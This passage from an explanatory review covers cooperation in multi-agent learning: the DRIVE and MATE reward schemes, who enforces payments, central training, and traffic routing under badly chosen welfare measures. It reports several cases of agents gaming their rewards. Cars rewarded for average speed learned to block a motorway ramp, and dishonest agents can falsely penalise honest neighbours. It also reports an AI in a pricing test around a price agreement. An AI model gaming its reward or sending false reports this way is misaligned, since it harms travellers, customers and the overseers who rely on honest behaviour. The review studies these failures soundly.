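| Contract | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| MATE | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
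| DRIVE | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Even with the inequality penalties, an agent in this game earns more reward by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating. To change that, β, the weight on the penalty for earning more than others, would have to exceed 0.25. The penalty values that worked well in Harvest and Clean Up therefore may not suit other games.

MATE barely works at these payoffs, because a player facing a defector gets 1 whether it cooperates or defects. If all the original rewards were ten times as large, the same tokens would leave that player with 1 for cooperating and 10 for defecting. DRIVE's adjustments, by contrast, would grow with the rewards.

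Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in coin games with two and four agents, and in Harvest with 12 agents. In one set of tests, rewards grew to about five times their original size during training, and in another they shrank to about 2% of their original size. Cooperation under DRIVE hardly changed in either set. In a test where rewards changed irregularly, cooperation fell briefly when the rewards came close to zero, then recovered.

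Cooperation under MATE fell substantially in all but one of the tests with changing rewards. When rewards stayed the same, MATE did about as well as DRIVE, and slightly better in Harvest. DRIVE's advantage is that designers don't have to reset the payments. But the tests changed every agent's reward in the same way. If a faulty sensor doubled only one agent's reward, DRIVE might treat that agent as an exploiter.

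### Who makes the agents pay?

In these experiments, the training software changes the rewards, so an agent can't withhold what it owes. When different companies own the agents, somebody has to check what happened and collect the payment. For driverless cars, this could be a road operator that bills their owners. Two companies that sign a contract can go to court, but they still need records showing who broke it.

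Altmann and colleagues examined what happens when agents don't follow DRIVE's rules. An agent that sends no requests may avoid a penalty for a while, but it gives up payments it could have received. If no agents take part, they go back to ordinary learning, and mutual defection can return.

False replies are a more serious problem. Because DRIVE uses the lowest reply, one dishonest neighbour could impose a large penalty on an agent that had done nothing wrong, even if all the agent's other neighbours were honest. Honest neighbours can still make sure that defectors are penalised, as long as every defector has at least one honest neighbour.

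Enforcement can also make harmful agreements last longer. In the vending machine test, GPT-5.6 Sol undercut a price agreement by one cent. A contract that penalized undercutting could have kept the price high, at customers' expense. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, and an operator of automatic contracts would need a similar rule.

### Central training and control

Designers could avoid many of these payments by training the agents together. In a common arrangement, the training software uses information about all the agents, but each agent then acts on what it observes itself. Designers could also use central control, in which a single system makes every decision during use.

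Central training lets agents learn from information that no single agent has, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. Four of the seven algorithms in the two-route test used it, but only one of those four, MAPPO, succeeded. IPPO, which didn't use central training, also succeeded.

Psarou and colleagues also tested more centralised versions of IPPO and MAPPO. When they started from the better route, both ended with trips averaging 75.2 seconds, compared with 57.4 and 54.0 for the ordinary versions. When they started from the worse route, centralised IPPO cut the average from 65.9 to 39.5 seconds, while centralised MAPPO brought no improvement. There is reason to be cautious about the 39.5-second result because it is well below the 53.1 seconds that the study treats as the best possible average.

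Results in games are also mixed. Guo and colleagues found that MAPPO did well in Clean Up, but that its training was less stable because one part of the system had to process every agent's observations. In Gift Refinement and one of the Harvest games, MAPPO did worse than independent agents with a common reward.

Full central control becomes difficult as the number of agents grows. The 377 learning cars in Csömör had three routes each, giving about 10¹⁸⁰ possible combinations. A central controller would have to find a good combination without checking them all.

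Psarou and colleagues warn that centralisation could also require travellers to share their starting points and destinations. These can reveal where a person lives or which clinic they visit. Travellers might give false destinations if that got them a faster route.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* describes agents that try to raise the group's average reward while keeping their reward functions private. The agents still have to communicate, so designers need to check what the messages reveal.

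### When the common good is wrongly measured

The strongest of these remedies can also do the most damage if designers choose the wrong measure of the common good. For example, a city might reward every driverless car for average traffic speed, but cars rewarded this way in the merging experiment learned to block a motorway ramp. A difference reward for each car would not help, because any choice that raised the average speed would also raise that car's reward. Separate systems with different goals would at least be less likely to all make the same mistake.

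In a test problem used by Rădulescu and colleagues, 100 agents choose between six sections of a beach, each with room for six. A section with x agents scores x × e^(−x/6), and G is the total for all the sections. G is highest, at 11.04, when 70 agents are in one section and six are in each of the others. Spreading the agents out evenly scores only about 6.2. Agents with difference rewards were among those that scored highest, but few people would want to organise a beach by crowding most visitors into one section.

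Adding up everyone's travel time can also hide which drivers have longer trips. Suppose one traffic plan gives all drivers a 40-minute trip, while another gives half of them 20 minutes and the other half 58. The second has the lower average, at 39 minutes, but many people would prefer the first. de Grange, Muñoz and Troncoso show that assigning traffic to minimise total cost can make society worse off by a broader measure of welfare.

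A remedy can still work if the measure it relies on is only slightly wrong. In Pigou's example, a fixed toll worth 20 or 40 minutes instead of the optimal 30 would give an average trip of 46.7 minutes, 1.7 minutes longer than the best possible.

Leaving an affected group out of the calculation can matter much more. Suppose the narrow road runs past houses, and each car causes residents harm equal to 30 minutes of a driver's time. The best share of drivers on that road falls from a half to a quarter, so a city that counted only drivers would send twice as many cars past the houses as it should. The right toll rises from 30 minutes to 45.

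A second reply is to choose a measure that avoids comparisons between travellers that nobody can justify. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) points out that adding up travellers' costs assumes we can compare one traveller's costs exactly with another's. Alternatives include judging a plan by how its worst-off traveller fares, or multiplying the travellers' benefits together, which economists call Nash social welfare.

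Suppose plan A gives two travellers benefits of 6 and 2, and plan B gives them 3 and 3. Plan A has the higher sum, 8 against 6. But if the second traveller's benefits count four times as much, plan B has the higher sum, 15 against 14. Plan A has the higher product in both cases, 12 against 9 and then 48 against 36. Comparing products avoids having to decide how much one traveller's benefit is worth compared with another's, but a city still has to decide whether to include residents.

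Designers can also check the result against measures they did not use in training. Hughes and colleagues reported how equally agents shared their rewards and how long the apples lasted, as well as the total harvest. A city could track the longest waits and the traffic on residential streets. Keeping part of each agent's individual reward might limit the effect of a bad shared measure, but it would bring back some of the original conflict.

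Finally, a city can introduce a change as a trial, as Stockholm did with its congestion charge. It can then compare conditions before, during and after the trial, and ask people who were not part of the original measure whether they are better off.
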